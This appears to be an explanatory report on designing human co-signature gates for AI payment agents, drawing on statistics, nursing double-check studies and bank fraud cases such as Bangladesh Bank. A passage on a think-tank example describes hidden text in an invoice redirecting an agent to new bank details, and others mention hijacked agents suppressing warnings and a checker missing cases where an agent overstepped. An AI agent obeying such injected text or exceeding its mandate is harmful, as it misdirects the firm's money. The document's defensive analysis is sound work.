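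A payment agent is an aid of this kind. Suppose it correctly matches 500 invoices to their orders and marks each one "matched". Then a forged order causes it to mark a false invoice the same way. A signer who has learned to trust the mark will look at it instead of the order, and the agent's good record makes that trust more likely.

The gate can require the signer to do some independent work. For example, it could show the invoice first, have the signer type in the amount and the last four digits of the account number, and then compare these with the payment. This takes perhaps 20 seconds and would catch an agent that had misread a $9,600 invoice as $96,000, but not a forged invoice, because the signer would copy the false account number correctly.

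### What a 99% approval rate can hide

A manager might look at the gate's records, see that an employee approves 99% of requests and conclude that the employee is careless. The rate alone cannot show this. Let *b* be the share of requests that are bad, *d* the share of bad requests the signer refuses and *f* the share of good requests the signer refuses. The approval rate is then:

*A* = 1 − [*b*·*d* + (1 − *b*)·*f*]

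Many combinations give the same result. Each of these signers has reviewed 1,000 requests:

| Signer | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate | Bad requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| Ben | 20 | 10 | 0 | 99% | 50% |
| Carla | 10 | 0 | 10 | 99% | 0% |

Ana and Carla have the same approval rate, even though Ana made no mistakes and Carla approved every bad payment and delayed payment to ten honest suppliers.

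The 97% figure for Claude Code is ambiguous for the same reason. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them, and a reviewer who approved 97% would look cautious. The planted command resolved this ambiguity because Anthropic knew it was bad and could therefore measure *d* directly.

### Planted test payments

A firm can test its signers by occasionally sending them a false request and recording whether they refuse it. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose X-ray software sometimes adds a picture of a weapon to the image of a harmless bag. The payment system must block test payments even if every signer approves them. The tests should also copy real frauds, such as a changed account number under a familiar supplier's name, because refusing a payment to "Test Company" shows very little about whether a signer would catch a real fraud.

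A firm needs many tests to learn much about one signer. If a signer gets one test a month and refuses all 12 in a year, their true catch rate could still be as low as 78%, since someone with that rate would pass 12 in a row about one time in 20 (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The firm learns more about the signers as a group. If five signers pass all 60 of their combined tests, their average catch rate is probably above 95%, at least for frauds like the ones in the tests.

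Planted tests may also keep signers alert, because a person who never sees a bad payment has little reason to look for one. Anthropic's experiment did not test whether planted tests have this effect. The firm should tell signers that tests occur and use missed tests to train them. If the firm punishes signers for missing a test, they may protect themselves by refusing any slightly unusual payment, which raises *f* and annoys suppliers.

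### Calling back on a known number

The Arup fraud ended when staff contacted head office. The same contact before the first transfer would probably have prevented the whole loss, so Arup is a strong example in favour of call-backs, though it is only one case. Hong Kong's police recommend confirming a remittance request by phone, and IFEC (2025), the city's investor education body, recommends calling the person directly and agreeing a secret code word in advance. The advice is sensible, but neither body reports how much fraud it prevents.

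A call-back works because the signer chooses the channel, so the phone number must come from a record that neither the agent nor the sender of the request can edit. If the agent maintains the supplier list, an attacker can have it change a supplier's phone number and then the bank details, and the signer's call will go to the attacker. An incoming call does not count as a call-back, and the agent should not make the call for the signer.

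When a signer calls a supplier to check a payment, the person who answers has to know which account the supplier uses. A switchboard operator may be able to confirm only that invoice 7731 exists. The signer should ask the accounts department to read out the account number, instead of reading it to them and waiting for a yes.

Calls take little time if the firm reserves them for new payees, changed bank details and unusual instructions from senior staff. If three of the firm's 20 large payments a month need a ten-minute call, that is half an hour's work. If every payment needed one, signers would soon start skipping them.

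### Payee-name checks and delays

In a payee-name check (called Confirmation of Payee by British banks), the bank compares the name on the payment with the name on the account and warns the payer if they differ. This works well against forged letters announcing a supplier's new bank account, because the payment carries the supplier's name but the account belongs to someone else. The gate should run the check itself and show the signers the result, since a hijacked agent could leave out the warning.

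The name check doesn't stop a fraudster who can explain the name on the account. The fraudster can say that the supplier now collects its debts through another company, and give the real name on that company's account. If the false finance chief gave the Arup employee the correct names for the five accounts, all of them would have matched. The check can't be used for an ordinary blockchain address, which has no account name. It also produces false warnings, because many businesses trade under a name that differs from the one on their account, and signers who see a mismatch every week will learn to ignore it.

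A delay gives people time to think and weakens any claim that the payment must go out at once, but it may achieve little on its own. The Arup employee believed the story for about a week, so a one-day hold would have stopped only the transfers from the last day before the discovery, unless someone had used the time to call the London head office.

The firm should therefore combine the delay with a notice to someone who can recognise the fraud. If a payment rests on an instruction from the finance chief, the gate could hold the money for 24 hours and notify the real finance chief, using contact details on file. For a change of bank details, it could notify the supplier at its old address. The case for combining the two is strongest for blockchain payments, which are irreversible. The firm should also decide in advance who can shorten the wait in a genuine emergency, because otherwise fraudsters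 will invent reasons to skip it.

### Limits on requests

Limiting the number of requests addresses fatigue but does not keep signers from being deceived by a convincing story. Anthropic's experiment gives some support for limits, but testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so the requests themselves also have to be better.

The gate should limit how many requests one agent can have open and queue the rest. It should never approve a payment because the queue is full. A refused payment should not return as a new request unless a person reopens it, which would stop an attacker from wearing down a signer as in the Uber case. Similarly, Claude Code has to go back to asking a person after its automatic checker blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A payment gate could freeze an agent after two refusals. However, an attacker could fill the queue to delay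 honest payments, so signers need a way to move an urgent one forward.

An automatic checker can also reduce the number of requests signers see by rejecting obvious errors first, but it should not approve large payments in their place. Anthropic's checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent overstepped, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A checker that never reads the invoice is hard to mislead through it, but it also cannot detect that the invoice and payment amounts differ.

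### Who bears the loss

People and companies take more care when they will pay for a mistake. In the United States, state law on commercial payments puts much of that cost on the company making the payment. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a note from the law firm Goodwin, explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment, even an unauthorised one. A company with a weak co-signature gate therefore pays for the resulting losses, while the bank has less reason to check anything beyond the agreed procedure.

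Britain puts more of the cost on banks. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. The sending and receiving banks share the cost equally, so the receiving bank has a reason to look for thieves among its own customers. Because refunds could make payers less careful, banks can refuse a claim from a customer who was grossly negligent. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, so a company of Arup's size could not use it.

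Neither system makes the individual signer pay for a loss, so the firm itself has to encourage signers to be careful, mainly by giving them enough time to review payments and by backing them when they delay one. Threats can do harm by delaying reports of mistakes. IC3 says it can alert banks quickly enough to freeze stolen money in some cases, but an employee who expects to be fired may spend the first day hoping that the mistake isn't real instead of reporting it.

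### When the fraudster deceives the agent

These rules assume that a person made the decision. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, gives the example of a very small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent pays without the owner ever seeing the payment.

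The business has two ways to seek a refund in Britain, and both are uncertain. It could claim that the payment was unauthorised, but the law allows a customer to consent in advance, and the bank can argue that the owner did so by letting the agent pay invoices. Or it could claim under the scheme for authorised fraud, which covers fraudsters who "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer". Here the fraudster deceived software, and it is unclear from the rules whether that counts.

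A co-signature gate probably makes the second claim easier for payments above its threshold, because the fraudster has then deceived a person too. Payments below the threshold remain in the uncertain area, though a narrow mandate may help. If the owner allowed the agent to pay only existing suppliers at verified bank details, the bank has a harder time arguing that the owner consented to paying a new account.

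Goodwin regards US law between customer and bank as largely settled. A customer who gives an agent the means to pay is responsible for what it does, unless they had told the bank they had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures. Whether the customer can recover the money from the agent's provider remains an open question. No statute covers this, so the outcome depends on what the user asked for, how the agent interpreted the request and what records exist.

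Those records may not show whether a payment followed the user's instruction. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes an agent that buys a shirt after its user told it only to find one. The shop, the payment service and the agent's provider can each have an accurate record, yet none connects the charge to the instruction. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require such agents to record their actions as they happen, but it does not expressly require evidence linking different companies' records. A firm can create that link for its own payments by storing the original instruction, the invoice as the agent received it, the screen each signer saw and the approvals under one payment number.

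## What a second approver adds

A firm asks for a second signature because the first signer may be deceived, tired or dishonest. Roberts, in *To stop scammers, banks should offer dual approval of transactions*, argues that banks should offer ordinary customers the same protection because two people are much harder to trick than one. The argument is sound for stolen keys, but two people who read the same false request may make the same mistake.

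### How often both signers miss the same payment

Suppose each signer misses a bad payment with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *r*. The chance that both miss it is:

P(both miss) = *p*² + *r*·*p*·(1 − *p*)

If *r* is 0, a mistake by one signer doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. If *r* is 1, both signers miss exactly the same payments, so the second adds nothing.

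| Correlation *r* | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.25% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 20% | 5% |

Dividing the formula by *p* gives *p* + *r*(1 − *p*), the chance that the second signer misses a bad payment the first has missed. With *p* at 20% and *r* at 0.5, that is 60%, so a colleague who catches 80% of all bad payments catches only 40% of the ones that got past the first signer. Better signers don't solve this, because with *p* at 5% and the same *r*, the second signer still misses just over half of what the first missed.

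Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured this effect in language models that had to infer something hidden about a teammate, such as the convention behind a hint in the card game Hanabi. GPT-5.4-mini had an error rate of 32%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had one of 11%. The chance that three copies of the same model all misread the same teammate fell only from 16% to 9%, although independent errors would have reduced it to about 0.15%. They found a milder version of the pattern in people.

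Correlation between signers does have one benefit: it delays fewer honest payments. If each signer wrongly refuses 5% of honest payments and a single refusal stops a payment, independent signers stop 9.75% of them, while signers who always agree stop only 5%.

How the gate treats refusals matters even more in a two-of-five group. Suppose all five employees answer, each misses 20% of bad payments independently, and the gate ignores refusals. A bad payment then goes through if at least two of the five miss it, which happens 26% of the time, compared with 20% for a single signer. If one refusal ends the attempt, as in Schrock's format, the bad payment goes through only when the first two people to answer both miss it, and the figure returns to 4%.

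Requiring more approvals helps less than it seems to when approvers' votes are correlated. According to *Odds Law* (2026), *n* voters whose votes have correlation *r* are worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent voters. At a correlation of 0.5, two signers are worth 1.3 independent ones, five are worth 1.7, and no number of signers is worth more than two. The formula describes how much a group's average vote varies, not the chance that every signer misses a bad payment, so it is only a rough guide for a gate.

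### What makes the errors alike

When one cause defeats several safeguards, engineers call it a common-mode failure. In a classic example, an accident destroyed the part of a DC-10 airliner's fuselage that all three hydraulic lines ran through. At Bybit, the false web page similarly deceived three signers.

A summary written by the agent has a similar effect even when the screen is accurate. In an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two candidate answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. Seeing the answers helped them a lot when the model was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong, though they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Two signers who read the same wrong summary would tend to make the same mistake.

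Signers can also create a shared influence without noticing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many people now privately consult the same authoritative AI source. If both employees paste the invoice into the same chatbot and ask whether it looks genuine, the firm gets something closer to one opinion than two. Shared training is a subtler influence, since two people who learned to spot fraud by looking for misspelled names will both accept a well-written forgery.

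AI help doesn't always make people's errors more alike, though. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, found that a measure of shared errors fell from 47 without AI to 26 with AI help during the task. Perhaps the AI resolved some of the hard cases that everyone had been getting wrong. This is reassuring if the agent is honest, but a hijacked agent would give its worst advice on the payment that mattered. Even without AI, a majority vote in the study was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 75.6% if the errors had been independent.

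The last cause is that signers rely on each other. A signer who expects a colleague to read the invoice may not read it, which raises both *p* and *r*.

### Experiments with two people and a computer

Watson and Sides note in *Check Mate* that confidence in two-person checks is common across high-hazard industries despite a lack of evidence for them. In the experiments closest to a payment gate, two people worked with an automated aid.

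*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a study in which 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs did a simulated flight task like the one in the automation-bias experiment. The computer aid failed to announce six events and recommended the wrong action six times. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong recommendations. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number.

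Telling participants that they must verify the aid's advice did not help either, nor did putting the word "Verify" on the screen. Teaching them about these two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong recommendations they followed from 3.84 under ordinary instructions to 2.59, but did not help them notice unannounced events. A payment gate should do somewhat better, because Skitka's co-pilots had to solve multiplication problems at the same time and only the pilot could press the buttons, whereas a second signer can stop a payment by refusing.

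*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) looked more directly at effort. Participants checked an automated system alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Partners who expected only a team score made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, an effect psychologists call social loafing. Even their combined result was no better than one person's. Partners who expected individual feedback worked about as hard as people working alone, and together they found more failures than one person did.

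With the same drop at a gate, a signer who catches 80% of bad payments alone would catch 60%, so *p* would double to 40%. Even with independent errors, both signers would miss 16%, hardly better than the 20% that one signer would miss alone, and a correlation of only 0.17 would erase the difference. A firm should therefore tell signers that they will each see their own record on test payments. This is cheap, and the experiment gives good reason to think it works.

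### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals provide the largest body of evidence, because many of them require two nurses to check a dose before giving it. Westbrook, Li and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses through 5,140 doses at a children's hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*). The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. The nurses nearly always did one, but they checked independently in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5%, one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The required double checks were not significantly associated with fewer errors.

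When the second check was optional and nurses chose to do it, the odds of an error were 29% lower. The nurses may have been more careful in those cases anyway, which weakens the evidence, but the result fits the idea that people check better when they see a reason to.

A review of 13 studies, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), found insufficient evidence that two checkers are better than one. Only one of its three good-quality studies linked double-checking to fewer errors. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies were lacking, but argued in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers* that hospitals should still use independent checks judiciously. A simulation trial summarised in PSNet's *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018) gave that position some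 support, as pairs of nurses identified more errors than nurses checking alone.

A randomised trial published in March 2026, *Is independent double checking superior to single checking*, compared one check with two separate checks. Working in pairs, 82 nurses gave simulated doses in which the researchers had hidden errors. They caught 66.3% of the errors when one nurse checked and 77.7% when two checked independently. A single check therefore missed 33.7% (*p*), and if the two nurses' misses had been independent, only 11.4% of errors would have got past both. The actual figure was 22.3%, which corresponds to an *r* of about 0.49. This makes the 0.5 in the table realistic, although the 0.49 includes any loss of effort as well as shared blind spots.

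The results differed greatly with the nurses' experience. Nurses with at least five years' experience caught 63.2% of errors alone and 82.5% with a second check. Less experienced nurses caught 73.0% alone and 67.0% with a second check, a difference that could be chance. Two checkers who tend to miss the same errors still can't do worse than one for that reason alone, so if the drop is real, the nurses must have tried less hard. One sign of this is that the less experienced nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than as the first of two checkers.

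Westbrook (2026) concludes in *Outdated, overused and ineffective* that hospitals should stop requiring double checks and let nurses decide when to ask for one. A children's intensive care unit in the United States dropped its mandatory checks and saw no increase in errors, length of stay or deaths among 4,417 children. In Britain, Bradford Teaching Hospitals' *Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) sets out a feasibility study of removing unnecessary checks.

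Firms shouldn't apply that conclusion to large payments. Nurses' mistakes are usually accidents, but a payment gate also has to stop thieves and dishonest colleagues, and a second signature makes fraud harder even when nobody reads very carefully. The hospital evidence is more useful for deciding how to run the second check. Two checkers caught more errors than one in simulations where they checked separately, but brought no measurable benefit on wards where they rarely did.

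### Can another safeguard make things worse?

Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could reduce security. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, summarises the three reasons: one event can defeat all the guards at once, each guard may make less effort, and an organisation that feels safer may take more risks. A firm with a payment gate would be taking more risks if it let its agent deal with unknown suppliers because "two people sign everything". Norman's example of reduced effort is NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people took part in its reviews, but it crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down. A banking example is the three Citibank reviewers who passed the same mistaken payment.

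Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan had given a warning rather than a proof, because nobody knew how quickly each guard's effort falls as more guards are added. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each extra guard. The table applies both assumptions to people reviewing a payment and assumes that their errors are otherwise independent.

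| Reviewers | Bad payments caught, Sagan's assumption | Bad payments caught, Bunn's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |

Neither assumption comes from data. Under both, two reviewers are better than one, but the assumptions lead to different conclusions about a third and fifth reviewer. A computer simulation in Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but because it was built on Sagan's hypotheses, it cannot show how strong the effects are in practice. Bunn suggested testing this through exercises with mock attackers. Bunn also pointed out that a larger group makes a two-person rule possible, which helps against a dishonest insider.

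### Keeping the two reviews apart

A gate can show the second signer that the first has approved (sequential review) or hide each decision until both people have made one (blind review). The EU's AI Act requires separate verification by at least two people for certain high-risk systems, with an exemption for police and border uses where the requirement is disproportionate under the law, according to the text in *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025). To keep the reviews separate, the gate should send both requests at once, because a request sent only after the first approval reveals that decision. Some signers will then review a payment that a colleague has already refused, but this wastes little time because most payments are legitimate.

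Blind review also protects junior staff. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's preparation. An accounts clerk may feel the same about questioning the finance director. The two approvers can talk after both have decided.

Giving the signers different evidence can lower the correlation, but dividing the checks completely between them can let more bad payments through. Suppose half of all bad payments have a false bank account and the other half are for goods that never arrived. If one signer checks only accounts and the other only deliveries, only one of them can catch each bad payment, and 20% get through. That is worse than the 12% for two people who check everything with a correlation of 0.5. Both signers should therefore see the invoice, amount and account, and each should also have one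 source that the other doesn't. For example, a buyer could look at the delivery record while someone in accounts looks at the supplier's original bank form.

This is also the best reason to choose signers from different departments. They know different things and are less likely to share a boss who is pressing them to hurry. Two people from accounts may be better at spotting a strange bank detail, but they may not know whether anyone ordered the parts.

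Random assignment guards against collusion more than honest mistakes. Five employees can form ten pairs, so two dishonest employees have a one in ten chance of both being assigned a given payment. If the gate accepts the first two answers instead, those two can approve every payment together. A random pair may know nothing about the supplier, though, so a firm might randomly pick one approver from purchasing and one from accounts.

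The firm can measure whether these measures work by sending the same planted test payments to both signers. If each signer misses 20 of 100 tests and 12 of those misses are shared, *r* is (0.12 − 0.04) / 0.16, or 0.5. If only four are shared, *r* is 0. The gate has to record both signers' answers to each test, even after one of them refuses the payment.

### An AI model as one of the approvers

An AI model is a tempting second signer because it is always available and doesn't get bored. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a design in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person settles any disagreement. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection, they calculated that this design would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice. The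 second person would have to decide 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

The design did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI was wrong, the design did 11.9 points worse than people who had received the AI's advice. These cases matter most for payments, because an attacker will look for a payment the AI wrongly accepts.

A tie-break is also the wrong rule when one error costs far more than the other. Suppose each person misses 20% of bad payments, the AI misses 10%, and their errors are independent. If one person and the AI must both approve, 2% of bad payments get through. If a second person settles their disagreements, 7.2% get through, because that person sometimes overrules whichever of them was right. A firm should let an AI's refusal hold a payment for investigation and keep requiring two human approvals.

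The AI approver should not be another copy of the model that runs the agent, because Beaumaster and Schrater's copies often failed together. A different model is better but still not independent. Beaumaster and Schrater cite research showing that when two language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if the models are accurate. The 15 language models that did well with a truthful approval card are a reason to use AI as an extra check, but they don't show that AI fails on different payments from the human approvers.

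Signers should not see the AI's verdict before they decide. In *Working with robots and AI could lead to human complacency*, Thubron reports on the study *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), which found that people put less effort into a task when they believe a teammate, even a robot, has already done most of it. An AI's agreement can also make people stick to a mistake. In a quiz experiment, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), human teams consulted two AIs. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to take the correct advice 64.5% of the time.

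### Delay, absent signers and emergency overrides

Besides the time spent reading, a second signature can interrupt other work and cause delays. The independent checks in the nursing trial took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines, and Westbrook describes nurses interrupting other work to find a colleague while patients wait for pain relief. Zhao and colleagues list the lack of a second nurse, interruptions and time pressure among the reasons nurses skip the check.

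A larger group of signers solves most of the availability problem. If each person is reachable 90% of the time, a firm that needs two particular people can pay at once only 81% of the time. If any two of five people can approve, it can pay at once 99.95% of the time. But absences are correlated. All five may be asleep, at the same conference or on the same public holiday, so the firm should include someone in another office or time zone.

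When signers are hard to reach, people find ways around the gate. Norman adds this to Sagan's list as a fourth problem. The most dedicated workers defeat a control that stops them from doing their jobs, for example by propping open a locked door with a waste basket. Similarly, a finance manager might leave a phone and PIN with another signer before a flight. That signer could then give both approvals, and the records would show that two people had approved the payment.

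An official emergency override is safer than a secret one, but an attacker will try to use it. Suppose 95% of payments need two signers and 5% need only one, through the override. A fraudster who can create an emergency, perhaps with a false message that a supplier will stop deliveries at five o'clock, faces one signer every time. Protection against that fraudster depends on the override's own checks, however rarely honest staff use it.

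The override should therefore bring in substitute signers before it reduces the number of signatures required. The firm can enrol two reserve signers in advance and keep them on call. If it must also allow payments with a single signature, it should limit them to existing suppliers at bank details a person has already verified, with a low weekly cap on the total. The agent should have no way to request a single signature. The gate should notify all the other signers immediately, and one of them should review the payment the next working day, with the power to suspend the override.

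Not every urgent payment needs an override. Paying a $200 late fee on a $12,000 invoice is better than using the override if overriding raises the chance of losing the $12,000 by more than 1.7 percentage points. If staff use the override every week, the firm probably has too few signers or a threshold that is too low.

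## How maker-checker controls failed in banks

Court papers and official inquiries describe in detail how maker-checker controls failed at Barings, Bangladesh Bank, Punjab National Bank and Citibank. All four had people whose job was to check. Their checks failed for different reasons, so a stronger signature would have helped in some cases but not in others.

### Barings and the trader who ran his own back office

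Administrators took over the parent company of Barings, a London merchant bank, on 26 February 1995, after the discovery of massive losses at its Singapore futures business, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995). Nick Leeson, the manager in Singapore, was supposed to earn small, low-risk profits from price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges. Instead he placed large bets on Japanese markets and hid the losses in account 88888.

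At most trading firms, a separate settlement team (the back office) checks traders' work by comparing each trade with the exchange's records, then enters it in the books and arranges payment. Barings employed different people to trade and to settle trades in Singapore, but both groups took orders from Leeson, so he could make a trade and then tell the back office how to record it.

Barings' London office should have been a further check. When Leeson's bets lost money, the exchange demanded larger deposits, and he asked London to send the cash. The staff who sent it could see that the amount was correct and that the recipient was another Barings company, but they couldn't see the losing trades because they relied on reports from Leeson's own office. In 1994 the bank's internal auditors had warned that he controlled both trading and the back office, and had recommended that he give up the back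 office, but managers left him in charge of it.

Barings found the hidden account after Leeson fled Singapore on 23 February 1995. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, the loss was £827 million on 27 February and £927 million after the last positions were closed. A quarter of the loss arose on a single day, although the unauthorised trading had lasted more than two years.

The Board of Banking Supervision's official inquiry, *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), attributed the failure to unauthorised trading by one person, Nick Leeson. Lord Eatwell, opening a House of Lords debate on the report (1995), pointed out that it also listed "a total management failure" among the causes. Leeson's trades lost the money, and his managers had left nobody else in a position to see the losses.

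Barings' London staff needed trading records that Leeson could not edit. A bound signature on a trusted device would not have saved the bank, because the staff could have signed each transfer with the right amount and payee on the screen, and the money would still have covered Leeson's losses.

A firm would repeat the mistake if it let one agent both pay invoices and reconcile the bank account, which means comparing the firm's books with the bank's statement. Anyone who hijacked that agent could steal money and record the theft as an ordinary purchase. The firm should get its statements directly from the bank and assign the comparison to a person, or to software that the paying agent cannot change.

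### Stolen logins at Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, thieves ordered payments of nearly $1 billion from the Bangladesh central bank's account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They stole about $81 million. The U.S. Department of Justice blamed a North Korean hacking team in *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*.

The fullest public account is Bangladesh Bank's *Complaint* (2019), from a lawsuit against Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC), the Philippine bank that received the money. It gives this sequence, in Bangladesh time:

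| Time | What the attackers did |
|---|---|
| From January 2015 | Emailed employees a link to a fake CV, which installed malicious software |
| 29 January 2016 | Began moving through the network towards SWIFT, the system banks use to send each other payment messages |
| Thursday 4 February, 8:36 pm | Logged in to SWIFT after the bank had closed for its Friday and Saturday weekend |
| 8:55 pm to 10:30 pm | Sent 36 payment orders |
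| 11:30 pm to 1:00 am | Corrected 34 of the orders and sent them again |
| 3:59 am | Logged out, after which their software deleted records and disabled the printer that kept a paper copy of each order |

When a maker-checker control relies on passwords, a thief who steals logins for both roles can create and approve a payment without deceiving a checker. Swift (2016), the company that runs the interbank messaging network, described this method in a notice about attacks on two banks. Swift named neither bank, but the earlier one is generally taken to be Bangladesh Bank. In both attacks, the thieves obtained logins with authority to create, approve and submit messages.

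The New York Fed therefore received orders that looked properly authorized, and it said SWIFT had "fully authenticated" them (Fortune, 2016). That check could show that an order came through Bangladesh Bank's connection, but not that any employee had approved it.

#### What stopped most of the money

The first obstacle was a formatting error. The New York Fed rejected 35 of the 36 orders because they did not name the intermediary banks needed to route the money, according to *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2022). The court, a trial court despite its name, assumed Bangladesh Bank's allegations were true only to decide whether the case could continue. The one complete order sent $20 million to a "Shalika Fundation" in Sri Lanka. A bank there noticed the misspelling and the unusual size of the payment, and returned the money.

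The New York Fed's rejection messages went back to the hijacked system, and the attackers used them to fix the orders. On the second attempt, four payments totaling $81,001,662.12 went through within 36 minutes, while the other 30 did not. The count differs slightly in news reports. In *The New York Fed Came This Close to Stopping the $81 Million* (Bentley, 2016), officials say that the thieves resubmitted 35 orders and that the Fed paid five, including the Sri Lankan one. In both versions, the Fed blocked 30 orders and paid out $101 million.

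The Fed said it had stopped the 30 orders for a sanctions review and only later considered them potentially fraudulent, so this was hardly a successful fraud check. The Daily Star quotes the Fed's explanation that staff reviewed the flagged messages by hand, found them suspicious and decided to ask Bangladesh Bank about their purpose. The four paid orders also had warning signs. They went to individuals, which was rare for this customer, and a source close to Bangladesh Bank told Bentley that the same names appeared on some of the blocked orders. The Fed sent its questions on 4 and 5 February, and the attackers had deliberately timed the theft for a weekend in Bangladesh.

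The Philippine bank RCBC had the last chance to stop the money. It put a hold on the receiving accounts on 5 February, but senior managers removed it after about 45 minutes, according to allegations in *Bangladesh Bank v Rizal Commercial Banking Corp* (Supreme Court, New York County, 2023). On Monday 8 February, a public holiday in the Philippines, Bangladesh Bank sent requests to stop the payments. RCBC was not signed in to SWIFT and did not receive them until 9:11 the next morning. About $58.2 million then left the accounts before RCBC froze them at around 3:31 pm. RCBC argues that it was not part of any conspiracy.

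#### What a signature would have changed

A bound signature on a trusted device would probably have prevented the theft. The attackers had the employees' passwords, but the employees would also have had to approve each payment on phones that the attackers could not control from the bank's network.

Employee signatures could have stopped the attackers' orders only if the New York Fed had checked them itself and refused any order that lacked valid signatures from named employees. The attackers could have bypassed a check run on a computer inside Bangladesh Bank and sent the orders anyway. The New York Fed would also have needed a list of those employees' keys that nobody could change from Bangladesh Bank's network, because the attackers had more than a year to register keys of their own.

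The case also suggests that a co-signature gate should send the detailed reason for a refusal to a person and tell the agent only that the payment is on hold. A hijacked agent that learns exactly which field failed can correct it, just as the thieves corrected their 34 orders. Withholding the reason makes honest mistakes slower to fix, so a firm might still return simple formatting errors to the agent for small payments to existing suppliers.

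A confirmation is little help if it passes through the same compromised computers as the payment. Swift found that the thieves at the second bank had replaced the staff's PDF reader. When employees opened a report of the day's payments, the false reader hid the fraudulent ones. A firm whose agent runs on an employee's laptop should therefore check the bank's record of payments on another device.

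#### A login for sale in Brazil

Stolen access was still enough to move large sums in 2025. C&M Software connects smaller Brazilian financial firms to the central bank's payment systems, including the instant payment system Pix. In July 2025, São Paulo police arrested one of its technicians and said he had sold his login to hackers for 15,000 reais (about $2,750). Police estimated that one customer, the financial firm BMP, lost 541 million reais (about $100 million).

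The case is only partly comparable with a maker-checker failure, because the attackers sent payments through a supplier's software instead of posing as a clerk and a supervisor. It still shows why the strong form of device security is worth having. If payments must come from a trusted device, an employee who sells a password would also have to help the buyer with every payment. This protection would still fail if the login gave the buyer enough control to send payments without asking for a signature.

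### Punjab National Bank's second route

Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned Indian bank, told stock exchanges in February 2018 that it had found about $1.77 billion of fraudulent transactions at one branch in Mumbai. Later estimates were above $2 billion. The fraud used letters of undertaking, in which one bank promises to repay a short-term loan that another bank makes to an importer. The importers were companies linked to the jewellers Nirav Modi and Mehul Choksi, who have denied wrongdoing.

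The branch should have recorded each letter in the bank's main ledger and checked it against the customer's credit limit or a cash deposit. One employee should then have entered a SWIFT message to the lending bank, and others should have checked and released it. According to the bank and Indian investigators, a deputy manager left the letters out of the ledger and sent the SWIFT messages anyway. The two systems were not connected, so a promise could go out over SWIFT without being recorded in the ledger. Investigators also alleged that the deputy manager used colleagues' passwords to supply the missing approvals.

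The letters were not in the ledger, so anyone who reviewed it saw nothing wrong. The lending banks, mostly overseas branches of other Indian banks, received genuine messages from Punjab National Bank and paid out the loans. As old loans came due, they were repaid with new loans issued against new letters, so for years no lender had reason to complain of an unpaid debt.

The fraud came to light after the deputy manager retired in 2017. When the companies asked for more letters in January 2018, the new officials wanted a cash deposit for the full amount. The companies replied that they had never had to provide one, and the officials looked for the earlier letters in the ledger and found none. India's central bank said afterwards that it had warned banks about the misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016. It gave them until 30 April 2018 to connect SWIFT to their ledgers.

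Bound signatures on trusted devices would have prevented fraud with borrowed passwords, as long as the colleagues were honest and kept their phones. They would have blocked the second route only if the SWIFT system or the lending banks had rejected every letter without the required signatures. They also would not have stopped willing accomplices, and investigators charged several other bank employees.

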